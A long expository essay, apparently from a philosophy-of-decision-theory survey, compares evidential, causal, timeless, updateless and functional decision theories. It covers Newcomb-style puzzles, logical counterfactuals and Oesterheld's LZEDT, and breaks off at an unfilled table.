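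An EDT agent also cooperates, because her own cooperation is strong evidence of her twin's. But for a logical decision theory, the source of the correlation matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, because both compute the same function. If the calculators are both pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. They call the first kind of connection subjunctive dependence. A predictor who models the agent accurately depends on her decision function in this way, but a parasite that attracts people to cats does not. An agent who follows a logical decision theory can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and still pet the kitten.

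Douglas Hofstadter proposed an early version of this reasoning in *Scientific American* in 1983. A "superrational" player assumes that equally rational players in a symmetrical game will all reach the same answer, so she compares only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. Hofstadter asked twenty friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice applying to their games with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Universal cooperation would have earned everyone $57. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each. Superrationality is useful advice only for players who have good reason to think that the others reason as they do.

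Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) holds that an act can be a means to an end without causing it, provided the end would come about if the agent acted that way.

### Timeless decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) built this idea into causal graphs. Timeless decision theory (TDT) adds a node for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to the things that depend on it. The agent can be uncertain about this output, just as someone can be uncertain about a sum before working it out. In an earlier post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he summarised the rule as choosing "as though controlling the logical output" of an abstract computation.

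If x is what the agent has observed, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(if TDT(x) = a, then o | x) × U(o), summing over outcomes o

TDT(x) is the algorithm's output on input x. The x after the bar means the agent has updated on her observation. TDT therefore has a new supposition rule but uses the same kind of posterior as EDT and CDT. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a twin, and it agrees with CDT when an act and a harm merely share a cause.

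### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009, also changed what the agent does with her observations. Dai imagines a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The physical universe is a program that runs S as one of its parts. S isn't given the universe's program, so it takes a list of candidates and works out how each would run if S returned Y on input X.

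McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summing over possible histories E

E contains a complete record of how each candidate program runs, and U(E) is the value of those records. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition", because no realistic agent can work out every consequence of its output.

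The agent doesn't use X to rule out any program. If a program never runs S on input X, and doesn't otherwise depend on what S would return, it contributes the same amount to the total for every Y. The agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the other probabilities.

This method can still reproduce ordinary learning. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw without replacement. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. She therefore answers 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, as a Bayesian would.

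Dai corrected the theory in February 2010. In a passage that *UDT1.01* quotes, Dai admits having assumed that choosing the best output for each input would also produce the best overall strategy. In Dai's counterexample, one copy of an agent receives the number 1, another receives 2, and each must choose A or B. Each wins $10 if they choose differently. A copy that considers only its own input has to guess what the algorithm does with the other number. Since the situations are symmetrical, both copies may choose A and win nothing.

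The corrected version, UDT1.1, ranks policies instead:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f assigns an output to every possible input. The policies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are tied for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, and each then looks up the output for its own number. McAllister points out that the agent can rank the policies before receiving any input.

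### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) combines logical supposition with Dai's treatment of observations. Their 2017 paper gives a formula for each of three theories. In all three, the agent chooses the act a with the highest expected utility.

| Theory | Expected utility of a |
|---|---|
| EDT | E(V \| OBS = x, ACT = a) |
| CDT | E(V \| do(ACT = a), OBS = x) |
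| FDT | E(V \| do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) |

V is the utility of the outcome, and P is the agent's probability distribution. G is a graph of logical and causal dependencies. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own algorithm on inputs P, G and x. The model therefore refers to itself. This isn't a problem, because Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain an accurate description of itself, and the agent doesn't need to know the variable's value in advance.

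EDT and CDT condition on the observation x. In FDT, x appears only as an input to the algorithm, where it determines which variable the agent sets. An agent who observes something else sets a different variable but uses the same probabilities.

One formula in the paper seems to contradict this. It concerns Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent will take one box on seeing it there. For an agent who sees the million, Yudkowsky and Soares write an expectation that includes "OBS = full", as if she conditioned on the box being full. Their calculation, however, doesn't condition on this. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw no million. On seeing it, the two acts are worth

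- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

Each total includes cases where the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. If she conditioned on what she sees, taking one box would be worth $1,000,000 and taking both would be worth $1,001,000, so she would take both. Under FDT she takes one, so the calculation is updateless despite the notation.

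Yudkowsky and Soares defend this result by comparing it with a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue a dying hitchhiker only if she will pay him $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, an agent who follows EDT or CDT has no reason to pay. The driver foresees this and usually leaves her in the desert. An FDT agent pays, and usually survives. Many people think it is rational to pay the driver but also to take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure.

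They also describe a CDT agent in Damascus who could pay $1 for a coin that Death can't predict. The coin would raise her chance of survival from zero to a half, but she refuses it because she treats Death's location as independent of where she goes, and so acts as though her chance were already at least a half. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, with further counterexamples to both standard theories.

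The formula in the table chooses an act for one input at a time, as Dai's first version did. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a policy, but they think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009, separates TDT from the updateless theories. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that she would pay on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails.

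Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs her $100. Nesov stipulates that she will never meet Omega again. The coin also lands tails in nearly every branch of any quantum multiverse, so she can't pay to benefit another version of herself.

EDT, CDT and TDT agents refuse to pay, while UDT and FDT agents pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, notes that EDT and CDT agents would both see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. A TDT agent knows that Omega's prediction depends on her algorithm, but she has updated on tails, so she assigns zero probability to the case in which that prediction would earn her $10,000.

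Keeping the prior isn't enough to make an agent pay. If she considered only what her act causes, she would see a 50% chance of losing $100 and no possible gain, since paying can't cause a prediction that Omega makes when the coin lands the other way. She would then value the policy of paying at −$50.

Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega also depends on which predictors she expected to meet. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior probability is p for meeting No-mega and 1 − p for meeting Omega. A policy of paying gains an average of $4,950 with Omega but forgoes $10,000 with No-mega, so it is better only if 4,950 × (1 − p) is more than 10,000 × p, which requires p to be below about 33%. If she thought the two equally likely, she should refuse Omega even after meeting it. Some commenters answered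 that Omega's appearance makes No-mega irrelevant, but an updateless agent can't use that appearance to change p.

### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares take another test case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

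Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

An EDT agent who has received the letter reasons that she has no termites if she pays and certainly has them if she refuses. She compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly. A CDT agent refuses, since paying can't get rid of termites. A TDT agent also refuses, because her algorithm's output has no effect on the termites either. An FDT agent refuses because a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $10,000, compared with $10,990 for a policy of paying.

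An evidential agent could also refuse to pay if she compared policies using her prior probabilities. Her policy is evidence about whether she will get a letter, but not about whether she has termites. Her payment becomes evidence about termites only after she updates on the letter.

| Supposition | Probabilities | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Updated (EDT) | Refuses | Pays |
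| Causal | Updated (CDT) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Logical | Updated (TDT) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Causal | Prior | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential | Prior | Pays | Refuses |
| Logical | Prior (UDT, FDT) | Pays | Refuses |

"Logical" and "updateless" are therefore different properties. In these two problems, an updateless agent gets the same results whether she uses evidential or logical supposition, so neither problem shows that she needs to reason about impossible outputs.

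### Supposing the impossible

If an algorithm returns "pay" on a given input, it is logically impossible for it to return "refuse" on that input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything but 7336. Yet an FDT agent must work out what would follow from each output, including those her algorithm won't produce. Conditionals that assume an impossible output are called logical counterfactuals, or counterpossibles.

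The standard theories of conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, don't help, because they make every conditional with an impossible antecedent true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the problem with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false, but the standard theories make both true. Likewise, an agent using these theories would find that an output she won't produce would make her rich and also that it would ruin her.

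Huang and Wen's logic allows some of these conditionals to be false by adding worlds in which the laws of logic fail. But each model includes a stipulated function that selects which worlds are relevant to a given supposition, and an agent would still have to know which function to use. The logic allows for the judgement that the predictor would have foreseen a different output, but doesn't give the agent a way to reach it.

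FDT has a similar gap. The agent needs a graph G that correctly shows what depends on her algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares take this graph as given and call inferring it from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They also consider letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. The predictor predicts the function she actually uses, so she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like another one.

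They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may turn out to be impossible. This is somewhat reassuring, but mathematicians usually stop reasoning this way once someone proves the conjecture. The FDT agent has to keep considering what would follow if her algorithm returned something else, even if she is nearly certain what it will return.

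### Proof-based agents and the five-and-ten problem

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss one approach that uses graphs and another that uses a search for proofs. Vladimir Slepnev had described agents of the second kind on LessWrong in 2010. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that contains A and returns a utility. For each act a, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form

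if A() = a, then U() = u

The agent then takes the act with the highest proved value of u. In Newcomb's problem, suppose U runs A to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one. Nobody has to give it a graph, because it works out the dependence from the source code.

The weakness of this method is that in ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. This can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*. An agent can take either $5 or $10. Let S be the statement "if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0".

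1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. It takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of S is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. The agent's proof system can follow these steps, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. S is therefore provable. If the agent finds this proof before a better one, it takes the $5.

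Everything the agent proves is true, including the conditional that leads it to pass up the larger sum, $10. But that conditional gives no information about what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10.

One remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some act immediately takes that act. If S had a proof, the agent could use it to prove that it won't take the $10. It would then take the $10, and its proof system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, S has no proof. But the agent must search far enough to find any proof that would trigger the rule, and the rule blocks only one kind of misleading conditional. It doesn't define which conditionals an agent should use to choose.

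### Evidential or causal versions

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT in a form that resembles CDT, since the agent intervenes on a graph. They also mention an evidential version, in which the agent conditions on the statement that its algorithm returns action *a*. Dai prefers an approach of this kind, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Soares has recalled that this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to co-author the 2017 paper.

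The evidential version would not need the graph, but there is no agreed definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical statement. It may also share a weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares find in EDT. In their example, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If it does, she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. An EDT agent who is almost certain that she will take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She expects to lose $900 by taking it, so she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. This resembles the five-and-ten problem, except that the agent is misled by a probability rather than a proof.

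*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) revives the evidential approach for learning agents. Its agents have beliefs about both their environment and their own policies, and similarities in how different agents function link these beliefs. When an agent conditions on cooperating, it becomes more confident that similar agents will cooperate too. The paper presents this as a way to get the behaviour FDT aims for without logical counterfactuals, which it describes as not yet mathematically well defined. This may work for the twin prisoner's dilemma. But the theory is a form of action-evidential decision theory with ordinary Bayesian updating, so its agents should still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and give in to XOR blackmail.

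### Objections to functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that supposing a different output for FDT also means supposing that everyone who followed FDT in the same situation in the past acted differently. In one of his cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have a child, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that.

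A defender can point out that an FDT agent sets the theory's output only for particular beliefs and a particular observation, so a father with different beliefs might not be relevant. This limits how often the problem arises, but it doesn't help if the two choices are the same. Defenders then have to accept the result, as they accept leaving $1,000 in a transparent box.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* challenges the same point more strongly. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that she would take the right box. If it had forecast that she would take the left box, it would have left that box empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she will never meet another predictor.

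Under FDT, she should take the left box. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of $10^7 × 10^−24 = $10^−17, while taking the right box always costs $100. But she can see the bomb, so she knows she is in the one case where taking the left box kills her.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept similar reasoning elsewhere. In one of their blackmail cases, an agent can prevent $1,000,000 of damage only by paying $1,000, and the blackmailer threatens only people it expects to pay. They argue that she should refuse if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a thousand of the people who would refuse, even if she knows she is one of those mistakes. Their main defence is that agents who choose this way do better on average.

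That defence is unlikely to persuade MacAskill's side, because the average includes cases that the agent knows she is not in. The two sides disagree about whether she should still give those cases weight. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such choices as commitments, which makes choosing the left box easier to understand, because she is honouring a policy that was worth having. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects that decision theory is about which choices are sensible, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A commenter there replies that this wins the argument by definition. But the distinction between sensible choices and useful dispositions is real, and the compromise that CDT's defenders can accept in Newcomb's problem already relies on it.

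Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT agents do better to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, but they don't have a precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would. That agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a series of cases. The series starts with a smoking lesion that affects people's desires, moves to one that affects which decision rule they use, and ends with the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who smokes in the first case but takes one box in the last must say where the advice changes. The paper argues that FDT should recommend smoking even when the lesion affects the decision rule, because other people's decisions make no difference to the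 smoker. An FDT agent can reply that the advice changes when something in the world starts to predict her algorithm's output. This reply is principled, but it requires a clear difference between predicting an output and merely correlating with it.

MacAskill doubts that FDT can distinguish clearly enough between a predictor that uses a statistical sign, such as where the agent grew up, and one that builds a detailed model of her. If engineers gradually turned the first into the second, FDT's advice could change at some point even if the predictor's accuracy stayed the same. A graph with degrees of dependence might make the transition smoother, but the agent would still need to know how much of the correlation to count.

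Even supporters don't regard FDT as finished. One participant in the forum thread *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* thinks the right theory is probably a logical one, but that FDT is a particular formalisation with known faults.

MacAskill also asks what makes two processes instances of the same algorithm. In his example, a foreign calculator works like an ordinary one but shows a minus sign in front of every positive answer and none in front of a negative one. It might be computing a different function, or the same function in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks the calculator's physics doesn't settle which. If the predictor's model of an agent is like the foreign calculator, whether the agent takes one box or two could depend on how she interprets the model's symbols.

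## What the updateless theories avoid and what they still need

An agent who asks whether a predictor's model runs her algorithm might be trying to rule out worlds or to trace dependence. Ruling out worlds means working out where she could be. She can't rule out a world if something in it could be her, observing what she now observes. Tracing dependence means working out what would be different in the world if her algorithm returned a different output. An agent who follows EDT or CDT has to rule out worlds before she can compare her options. The best argument for Oesterheld's claim about logical decision theories is that an updateless agent can skip ruling out worlds.

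### Ruling out worlds

Let V(w, f) be the value of world w if the agent's algorithm follows policy f. An updateless agent who compares f with another policy g, using her prior P(w), calculates

EU(f) − EU(g) = Σ P(w) × [V(w, f) − V(w, g)], summing over worlds w

As with Dai's candidate programs, she can ignore any world in which nothing depends on her algorithm, because the bracket is zero there. Conditionalising such worlds away and rescaling the rest would multiply every difference between policies by the same number, so it couldn't change which policy is best.

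In Oesterheld's five-world example, the posterior of world 3 was 0, 1/5 or 1/3, depending on how the agent treated a borderline process that might have been an agent observing x. An EDT agent has to choose one of these values. An updateless agent leaves world 3 at its prior of 1/5, and that world affects her choice only if a different output from her algorithm would have changed something there.

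This argument assumes that the agent's total is a sum over worlds. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai allows more general preferences, which rank lists containing one history for each program the agent cares about. Suppose the agent wants at least one of two programs to end well. If the first will end well whatever she does, she has nothing to gain in the second, so a program she can't affect still matters to her choice. Even then, she needs to know how the first program ends, but not whether it contains her.

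Oesterheld's claim is too broad in one respect. Only the updateless theories avoid having to rule out worlds. Timeless decision theory is a logical decision theory, but its agent updates on her observation and so has to rule out worlds, as an EDT agent does.

### Tracing dependence

Tracing dependence is harder to avoid. In One Button Per World, suppose the agent in world 1 is certain to do whatever the updateless agent's algorithm outputs. Let d be the amount by which an output of "press" raises the probability that the agent in world 2 presses. With equal priors, pressing is better than not pressing by

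1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 50 × d

which is positive only if d is below 1/50. An EDT agent has the same threshold for q, the probability that the agent in world 2 is an instance of her. But d and q can be very different. Suppose the two agents always reach the same decision, by methods as different as merge sort and insertion sort. Someone who thinks that her instances must share her experiences may set q at 0 and press, although d is 1.

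Some of the puzzles about implementation are less serious for d than for q. Putnam could map a rock's states to those of any automaton, but the rock doesn't depend on the automaton in the sense that matters here. If the automaton's third state had been different, the mapping would have changed but the rock would have been the same. MacAskill's foreign calculator, which puts a minus sign in front of positive answers, also causes less trouble. An agent can predict its display without deciding what the minus sign means, because if 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, the display would have shown −7337 whatever function the calculator computes.

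Dai made a similar argument in a discussion under one of Bensinger's posts. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is above 2, will ever find any. So we can use a mathematical fact to predict what a physical object will do. The output of a decision algorithm is also a mathematical fact, and an agent can use it in the same way. She may be unsure whether a particular machine implements her algorithm, just as she may be unsure whether a particular computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem. Dai regards both as cases of a general problem that any intelligent system must solve to predict physical events using mathematics. On this view, there is no need for special bridge hypotheses about agents and their experiences.

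Yudkowsky replied that updateless decision theory might well supply part, but not all, of the bridge. The theory doesn't specify the prior over universes, or how an agent identifies the processes in a universe that are computationally isomorphic to her (carry out the same computation in another form). It also relies on a "mathematical intuition" that nobody knows how to build. Dai answered that reducing a problem to another that has to be solved anyway counts as solving it. Bensinger objected that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or helps us understand the original.

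They also disagreed about the agent's senses. Dai imagined a pre-processor that digitizes sensory data and passes it to the decision algorithm, which looks up the output its policy assigns to that input. Yudkowsky asked what happens when someone adds a new sensor. The old policy has no entry for the new kind of input. Treating the upgrade as the agent building a successor with different senses would require an account of when an agent can trust its successors. Yudkowsky thought it more natural to let an agent form hypotheses about which events in its own memory count as observations, which brings back bridge hypotheses.

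Dai seems to be right that tracing dependence needs no theory of experience. Slepnev's proof-searching agent shows how this could work in principle, since its proofs cover every copy that matters, however scrambled the universe's source code is. Yudkowsky is right that this leaves much undone. A real agent has neither the universe's source code nor the time to search for such proofs, and the five-and-ten problem shows that even true conditionals can mislead it.

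### A stand-in for the agent in every world

Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* starts from EDT. An agent who doesn't want to decide which worlds contain her can pretend that all of them do. Oesterheld builds a variant of EDT on this idea, called LZEDT, using "l-zombies", short for logical zombies. Benja Fallenstein coined the term for a person who could have existed but doesn't, meaning a program that would compute that person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody runs.

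1. Take every world model and add a stand-in for the agent, Z, which is causally isolated from everything else in that world.
2. Have the agent reason as if she were certain to be Z. Her observation x then occurs in every world, so it has a likelihood of 1 everywhere and the prior stays as it was.
3. Suppose an act a by conditioning on Z's output, and choose the act with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(w | Z(x) = a) × U(w), summing over worlds w

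Z can't affect anything, but its output is evidence about what similar processes do in the physical part of each world. Oesterheld presents Z as a useful fiction, so the agent doesn't have to believe that Z exists or that she might be Z.

A world model is complete, so each world in One Button Per World has two versions, one in which its agent presses the button and one in which she doesn't. Suppose all four models are equally likely beforehand and both agents are certain to do what Z does.

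| World model | Utility | Prior | If Z presses | If Z doesn't press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, pressed | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| World 1, not pressed | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| World 2, pressed | −50 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| World 2, not pressed | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Pressing is worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 50 = −24.5 and not pressing is worth 0, so the agent does not press. She never asks whether the agent in world 2 is an instance of her. In One Button Per Agent, the two agents are in the same world and either both press or both refrain. Pressing is then worth −49, so she again does not press.

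Oesterheld writes that LZEDT never presses in One Button Per World, even if world 2 obviously contains no implementation of it. This holds only if the agent in world 2 tends to do what Z does. If she decided by tossing her own coin, her chance of pressing would be the same whatever Z did, and pressing would be better than not pressing by 0.5. So someone still has to specify how Z's output correlates with events in each world, and LZEDT provides no method for this.

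LZEDT also needs no separate rule for counting instances. If Sleeping Beauty follows it, she bets like a halfer who follows EDT, without assigning a probability to today being Monday. A world with no agents may keep a high probability, but it doesn't affect her bets, since nothing there correlates with what Z does.

Oesterheld doubts the device because it maps the agent's algorithm to a fiction instead of to the things that really run it, which in a way is "a very wrong approach" to building a bridge. An alternative might be ordinary EDT with a generous bridge rule that counts anything that could be the agent as her. This would set q to 1 in One Button Per World and lead to the same refusal. But the agent would then have to know what could be her, which is a version of the original question.

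### Why the stand-in doesn't help CDT

A CDT agent who pretended to be Z would be indifferent between all her options. Intervening on Z's output changes nothing in the physical world, so

P(w | do(Z(x) = a)) = P(w)

for every act a. With the priors in the table, pressing and not pressing would each be worth 1/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 50 = −12.25. Oesterheld concludes that CDT works only with a bridge, because a CDT agent can't influence anyone through correlation.

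The repair is to change what counts as a cause, so that Z "logically causes" the choices of every physical process that runs the same algorithm. One can then draw arrows from Z to those processes and intervene on Z as before. This is close to functional decision theory, and Oesterheld had the impression in 2017 that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute preferred it to the evidential version.

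The arrows bring back much of what the stand-in was meant to remove. In One Button Per World, pressing is worth 0.5 more than not pressing if the only arrow goes to the agent in world 1, but 24.5 less if another arrow goes to the agent in world 2, so whoever draws the graph has to decide whether that second agent runs the same algorithm. The evidential version needs only a degree of correlation, which an agent could in principle estimate from how similar processes have behaved. The logical-causal version must also distinguish dependence on the algorithm from correlations with other causes, such as a shared gene.

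### Whether LZEDT is new

In a comment on the article, Dai objected that updateless decision theory "already incorporated this type of approach". Dai had intended it as a variant of EDT in which the agent conditions on a certain source code implementing a certain policy. Such an agent can keep considering every world without adding a stand-in to any. Dai thought LZEDT looked more complex and asked what additional problem it solved.

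Oesterheld replied that LZEDT differs from updateless decision theory in three ways. First, LZEDT chooses an act for the present observation and doesn't explicitly compare whole policies, so it resembles Dai's theory before the 2010 correction. Second, it isn't "logically updateless". An LZEDT agent who works out a digit of pi stops considering what would follow if the digit were different, whereas a logically updateless agent would still choose as if she hadn't worked it out. Third, updateless decision theory relies on an unspecified mathematical intuition, while LZEDT seems easy to specify formally, "assuming a solution to naturalized induction".

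That last condition weakens the claim, because if LZEDT can be written down only once naturalized induction is solved, it doesn't avoid the whole problem. Oesterheld may have meant the prior over worlds and the correlations with Z, which every theory of this kind needs. The other differences are real, but they concern which features an updateless theory should have. Oesterheld also acknowledged that LZEDT is probably equivalent to the most natural evidential form of logical decision theory, and said the main novelty was the reason for proposing it. Earlier work had mostly abandoned EDT because of cases like the smoking lesion, which Oesterheld doesn't think refute it.

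### Acting for worlds the evidence excludes

An LZEDT agent doesn't update on anything, including her own existence. Fallenstein devised a case that shows how much harm this can do. Omega, the honest predictor from counterfactual mugging, tossed a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it landed heads. The agent can now have Omega either save humanity or destroy it. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have saved humanity only if it predicted that she would choose destruction on heads. A policy of choosing destruction therefore gives humanity a 99.9% chance of survival, compared with 0.1% for a policy of choosing to save it.

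An agent who heard about this before the toss would want to bind herself to choose destruction. Fallenstein therefore changes the story so that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star system Alpha Centauri purple if the coin had landed tails. The agent has known all her life that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so she never had a reason to bind herself, yet a fully updateless agent still chooses to have humanity destroyed.

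In 2010 Fallenstein took this as a reason to be updateless only where the agent would once have wanted to bind herself, but later favoured choosing destruction even here. If the coin had landed tails, the agent might not have existed as a conscious being, but her decision process would still have existed as a mathematical object, and Omega would still have acted on its output. The process can't use the fact that someone is running it as evidence, because it would reason identically if nobody were. This reply is coherent, but it requires her to sacrifice everyone alive for people in a world she knows isn't actual, and the only reason to do so is a probability she would have assigned before she knew anything.

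In One Button Per World, if world 2 has a prior of p and both agents do what Z does, the agent presses only if (1 − p) × 1 is more than 50p, so p must be below 1/51. No observation can lower p. Evidence helps only if the agent in world 2 would have seen something different, because Z's output on x may then have little bearing on what she does. A prior that gives slightly too much weight to simple bridges, or to simple physics, can therefore fix the agent's choice permanently, whereas an agent who updates has some chance of correcting the error.

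This may matter less in a large universe. A comment on Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* considers an agent who updates only by excluding worlds in which she doesn't exist. If every world is large and random enough, each contains someone who sees what she sees, so she excludes none of them and acts as an updateless agent would. Her behaviour differs only if some worlds are small or deterministic, like Oesterheld's button worlds, which each contain a single agent.

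### Coin Flip Creation

Johannes Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) describes a problem in which the agent's existence is evidence. Omega presents her with Newcomb's two boxes and tells her that it created her. Before creating her, it tossed a coin. On heads, it made her so that she would take only the opaque box in this problem, and it put $1,000,000 in that box. On tails, it made her so that she would take both, and it left the opaque box empty.

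For an EDT agent, taking one box shows that the coin landed heads, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. CDT and TDT agents take both boxes, since their choice neither causes the result of the toss nor shares an algorithm with the coin. Treutlein thinks EDT is right and suspects that an updateless agent would take both boxes, as CDT and TDT agents do. In a second version, Omega still makes the agent according to the coin, but then simulates her and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The correlation between her choice and the money is the same as before, yet an updateless agent would now probably take one box. Treutlein finds it odd that adding the simulation should change the right answer.

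Commenters disagreed about the updateless verdict. Vladimir Nesov argued that an agent whose decision goes against the coin never faces the boxes, because Omega would have made a different agent in that world. Her choice therefore determines which world she inhabits, and the world with the million is better for her. If she cares equally about whoever Omega would have made if the coin had landed the other way, she should be indifferent, because one of them gets the million either way. Nesov describes an updateless agent as first identifying the events she controls and then comparing strategies, but here her strategy affects which events she controls, which makes tracing dependence harder than it first seemed.

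Oesterheld was unsure what LZEDT would do. Its choice seems to depend on how Z relates to the agent that Omega made. If the coin has no bearing on Z, Z's output is not evidence about the coin, and both options are worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 + 1/2 × $1,000 = $500,500. If Z's output is evidence of how Omega made the agent, LZEDT takes one box, as EDT does. An ordinary EDT agent doesn't have this difficulty, because she takes herself to be the agent that Omega made.

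The problem may be a poor test of any theory. *No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along* (2022) argues that it isn't a proper decision problem, because the coin has already fixed the agent's decision procedure. If Omega turns an agent who follows functional decision theory into one who takes one box, she no longer follows that theory. Treutlein anticipated this objection and replied that physics determines everyone's choices, in Newcomb's problem as much as here. The 2022 post answers that in Newcomb's problem the decision procedure still influences what the predictor does, whereas here the coin determines both the procedure and the money. That is a real difference, but an EDT agent will reply that she chooses by what her choice is evidence for, whether or not it influences anything.

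### Committing in advance

There is a less extreme way for an EDT agent to become updateless. If she expects to face problems like counterfactual mugging, she can adopt a policy now and bind herself to it. Oesterheld thinks this is the best justification for ordinary updatelessness. If o₀ is everything she has observed by the time she commits, she picks the policy f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ P(w | f, o₀) × U(w), summing over worlds w

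Later observations only determine which part of f applies. She therefore has to rule out worlds once, when she commits, and o₀ already includes the fact that she exists. The table assumes that she sets q to 0 in One Button Per World, even though the agent in world 2 does the same thing she does.

| | EDT without commitment | EDT that commits before the problem | LZEDT |
|---|---|---|---|
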